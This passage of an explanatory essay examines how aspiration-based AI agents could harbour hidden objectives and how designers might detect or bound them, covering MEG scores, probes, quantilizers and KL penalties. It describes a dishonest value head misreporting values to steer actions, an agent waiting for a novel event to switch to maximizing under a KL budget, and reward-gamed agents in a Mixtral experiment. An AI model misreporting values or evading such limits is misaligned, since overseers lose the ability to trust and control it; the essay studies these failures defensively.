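That causes a problem for aspiration agents, whose targets are often easy to meet. If the apple robot picked all its actions at random, walking would yield 4.5 apples on average, the bus 3 and staying at home 0, for an overall average of 2.5. Under MacDermott and colleagues' formulas, every policy that averages 2.5 apples therefore scores 0 for apples. This includes the crude rule that maximizes on 5/12 of errands and otherwise stays at home. A household that used this score to look for an apple maximizer would therefore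 miss one.

Measuring MEG for market visits is more informative. A robot that always takes the bus scores 0.04 out of a possible 1.10, while one that walks on 5/6 of its errands scores 0.27. The higher score might prompt someone to investigate. But MEG depends only on the policy, so an honest robot that happened to mix walking and staying at home would also score 0.27.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a MEG score depends heavily on which variables researchers choose, so a low score may mean only that they chose the wrong ones. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that examining a system's internals might work better, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's internal states.

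For an aspiration agent, applying the measure to the value head may be more useful than applying it to the robot. The head's outputs would count as its actions, and market visits as its possible goal. Researchers could then vary the household's request, as in the box-pushing experiment proposed earlier, and test whether the market-visit goal predicts the outputs better than accuracy does.

This also partly answers a philosophical objection from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on how researchers define goals and agents, and internal measures depend on how they interpret a network's states. That is a fair criticism of a single score for how goal-directed a system is. But the household only needs to know whether a value head's estimates change with things that have no bearing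 on their accuracy. An experiment can answer that without settling whether the head really has a goal.

### Looking inside the component

A more direct approach is to compare what a network represents internally with what it outputs. If researchers could decode "the bus is worth at least 2 apples" from a head that outputs 3.5, they would have evidence of a misreport rather than a mistake.

Arghal and colleagues made a similar comparison in their mazes. They trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations to reconstruct its internal map of the maze, then calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many moves that looked like failures to pursue the goal may therefore have resulted from an inaccurate internal map.

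The probe decoded about 75 per cent of the map's squares correctly before the model wrote out its reasoning, and about 60 per cent afterwards. The model's behaviour didn't change when the researchers replaced activations in a single layer to alter the map, only when they intervened in all the layers at once. So the probe could extract information from places where changing it had no effect. A similar probe on a value head might find the true value of the bus without showing whether the head used it.

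For now, interpretability is better for following up a suspicion than for certifying that a component is safe. Researchers have to know what to look for, and failing to find an objective about market visits wouldn't rule out one about bus rides.

### Limits that don't depend on finding anything

Because detection is so uncertain, designers may prefer to restrict what a hidden objective could achieve.

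| Limit | What it stops | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written decision algorithm | A trained policy that maximizes in place of the rule | Trained parts only inform the decision | Rules out a single network that turns observations into actions |
| Random choice of candidates | Selection of candidates by a component | Harmful actions are rare among adequate ones | The robot often passes over better actions |
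| More metrics in the aspiration | Objectives that the metrics capture | Designers can guess what a hidden objective is about | More values to learn, any of which may be false |
| Correction by apples received | Lasting errors of scale | An honest count, and time to adjust | The average can drift when the robot can't undo a surplus |
| Independent value heads | Errors the heads don't share | The heads fail for different reasons | More training, and someone to settle disagreements |
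| Closeness to a default policy | Obvious departures from normal behaviour | The default is safe and accurately known | Less room for new and better plans |
| Quantilizing | Large increases in the probability of harm | A trusted base distribution | Rare but excellent plans remain rare |

SatisfIA requires a hand-written decision algorithm in its Hypothesis IV. Such an algorithm gives engineers a place to put checks like the comparison of values above, and lets them decide what each component can see. For example, they could withhold the household's request from the value head, which would make it harder for the head to adjust its outputs to the request. But the hypothesis covers only the algorithm that turns information into actions, so if a trained network proposes the candidates, part of the decision happens outside the hand-written code. The requirement is also a considerable restriction,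 because language-model agents leave most of the decision to one large network.

Choosing candidates at random can expose a false value that would otherwise go unnoticed, and can make it work against the objective it was meant to serve. Suppose the robot picks one candidate at random from the under-achieving actions and one from the over-achieving actions. With correct values and an aspiration of 2.5, it reaches the market on 71 per cent of its errands. If the head overstates the bus's lower bound as 3.5, the bus becomes an over-achieving action, but the robot still picks it as a candidate half the time. It then rides with probability 2.5/3.5, buys one pack if it arrives in time, and averages 1.4 apples. Across all errands, the average falls to just under 2 apples and market visits fall to 65 per cent.

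The blunt method with values of 1,000 apples would still work, because it controls the robot whichever pair of candidates comes up. But comparing the values would reveal it, since staying at home can't be worth 1,000 apples.

Dima and colleagues propose a softer random choice, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(−β × its total safety penalty). If the penalties differ by at most *G*, no action can be more than exp(β*G*) times as likely as another, which is about 7.4 times when β*G* = 2. This limits the damage from false safety predictions, but it equally limits how strongly the robot avoids an action that really is dangerous.

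### More metrics, more counting and more heads

Extra metrics can also be the probabilities of events. The household could require that the chance of emptying a market stall stay below 1 per cent. If the forecasts are correct, this would stop a component from emptying a stall for any purpose. However, adding metrics gives a dishonest head more numbers to falsify. With *d* metrics, Dima and colleagues' method needs a value for every metric under each of *d* + 1 reference policies, or *d*(*d* + 1) values for each action. One metric therefore requires 2 values, and ten require 110.

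Correcting the aspiration by what the robot has received works well against errors of scale. The household already does this each week by asking for fewer apples when more are left. Suppose a bad value head makes the robot bring 1.5 times what the household requests. Requests settle at 14 apples and deliveries at the 21 that the household eats, and the reserve stops growing at 12 instead of 5. The household can also detect the error because it eats 21 apples while asking for only 14. But if a value head steers the robot while keeping the average correct, there is no surplus to correct.

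Independent value heads offer another kind of protection. If each of three heads gives a seriously wrong value 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong at once only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But heads trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so all three might wrongly learn to value red awnings.

It is also unclear what the rule should do when the heads disagree. A cautious maximizer can use the lowest estimate, which makes it less likely to choose an action that one head overrates. An aspiration agent has no equivalent option, because an error in either direction makes it miss its target. It would be safer to stop and ask the household, but this would be tiresome if the heads disagreed often.

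### Staying close to what people do

A designer could also keep the agent close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people shop. Dima and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π⁰) = the average, over actions drawn from π, of log[π(*a*)/π⁰(*a*)],

where π is the agent's policy and π⁰ the default. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If people never take an action, π⁰ gives it a probability of zero, and any policy that might take it has an infinite divergence.

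That protection disappears if the default is a learned approximation. Suppose people never bribe the bus driver, but a model trained on their behaviour gives bribery a probability of 1 in 1,000, because its training data doesn't rule bribery out. A robot that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how an optimizer could exploit a limit on its divergence from predicted human behaviour. They consider an ideal predictor that includes every possible explanation of human behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, then do whatever earns the most reward. If that takes 20 more bits to describe than "people behave normally", it starts with about a millionth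 of the normal explanation's weight. Past data can't reduce this share, because both explanations predict the same behaviour until the event occurs. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximizing while adding only about 20 bits of divergence, even if no human would ever do so.

More training data hardly helps. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

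They also tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher and rewarded them when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats from the original model for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of one half, and the agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. Switching to silence used most of their budget, but staying silent used little more of it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the original model to these agents 89 per cent of the time.

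Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Their agents also maximize reward within the budget, whereas an aspiration rule wouldn't normally search for an easy way around a KL penalty. An optimizing component inside the agent might, and the penalty would be needed for that case. A penalty based on a learned default is therefore a reasonable guard against accidental odd behavior but a weak one against hidden optimization.

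### A bound that ignores the value head

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as an "error-tolerant" framework for software agents. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated value and samples from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour.

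Let γ(*a*) be the probability of an action under the base distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1. It therefore takes any action with a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm the action causes, which is never negative, then

expected harm = the sum of (probability of *a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × the sum of γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

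The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantilizer causes at most 1/*q* times as much. If ordinary behaviour causes a certain harm once in 10,000 errands and *q* is 0.1, the limit is once in 1,000. The estimated values determine the ranking but don't appear in the bound, so the bound holds whatever the value head outputs. At worst, a malicious head can rank every harmful action in the top tenth.

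A quantilizer's limit is much stricter than a KL budget of similar size. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 diverges from its base distribution by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. But an agent limited only by a budget of 2.3 nats could raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 32 per cent, because the budget restricts only the average change in log probability, not the change for each action as the quantilizer does.

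The bound applies to one draw, as does the limit on choosing among eight sampled plans. If the robot quantilized separately at four steps of an errand, a harmful sequence could become 10⁴ times as likely, enough to turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into a certainty. Drawing a complete plan once avoids this compounding.

The aspiration rule alone has no such bound. Suppose one ordinary errand in 10,000 involves a service that buys every apple in town. If the head gives that service a range of 0 to 6 apples and every other action exactly 6, the robot hires the service every time. The probability of harm is then 10,000 times higher, and the factor would be larger for a rarer harm.

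Taylor's argument suggests a repair. Suppose the robot draws its under-achieving candidate from the base distribution, restricted to the actions that the head's values class as under-achieving, and draws its over-achieving candidate in the same way. If these two classes have total probabilities *m*₋ and *m*₊ under the base distribution, the robot takes any action with a probability of at most

γ(*a*) × (1/*m*₋ + 1/*m*₊).

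A dishonest head can make this factor large by leaving almost no ordinary behaviour in one class, for example by giving every action but one a value of 6. If the rule refused to act unless each class contained at least a fifth of ordinary behaviour, the factor could not exceed 10, the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Algorithm 1 has no such requirement. With one, the rule would have to turn down any request that ordinary actions rarely exceed or rarely fall short of. The bound would again apply to only one choice.

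Dima and colleagues note that one can also modify their algorithm to behave like a quantilizer, though only for a single metric. Quantilizing would also bring the household more apples than it asked for, because it samples from the plans with the highest expected number of apples. Ranking plans by closeness to 2.5 apples would fix that. It would also favour plans with elaborate error correction, but only by a factor of up to ten.

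### When the base distribution is learned

All these bounds multiply the harm in the base distribution, so they are weak when that distribution makes harm likely. People might choose a harmful plan once in 10,000 errands, while a learned model of human shopping gives it a probability of 1 in 100. The limit for *q* = 0.1 would then rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Cohen and colleagues' argument suggests that such errors are most likely in new situations, where a careful predictor has to leave many possibilities open. When the language model's eight plans all reserved apples at every stall, the base distribution caused the harm every time, so the bound would allow it every time too.

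Cohen and colleagues propose learning the base distribution pessimistically. Their imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any model of human behaviour that is still plausible given the data. If the true model is among them, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Taylor's bound would carry over if the quantilizer still divided by *q* and asked for help whenever less than *q* was left. It would then cause at most 1/*q* times the harm that people really cause.

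The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody can run the ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues don't yet know how to approximate it. They think a group of separately trained models might be a step toward this, but hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant explanations.
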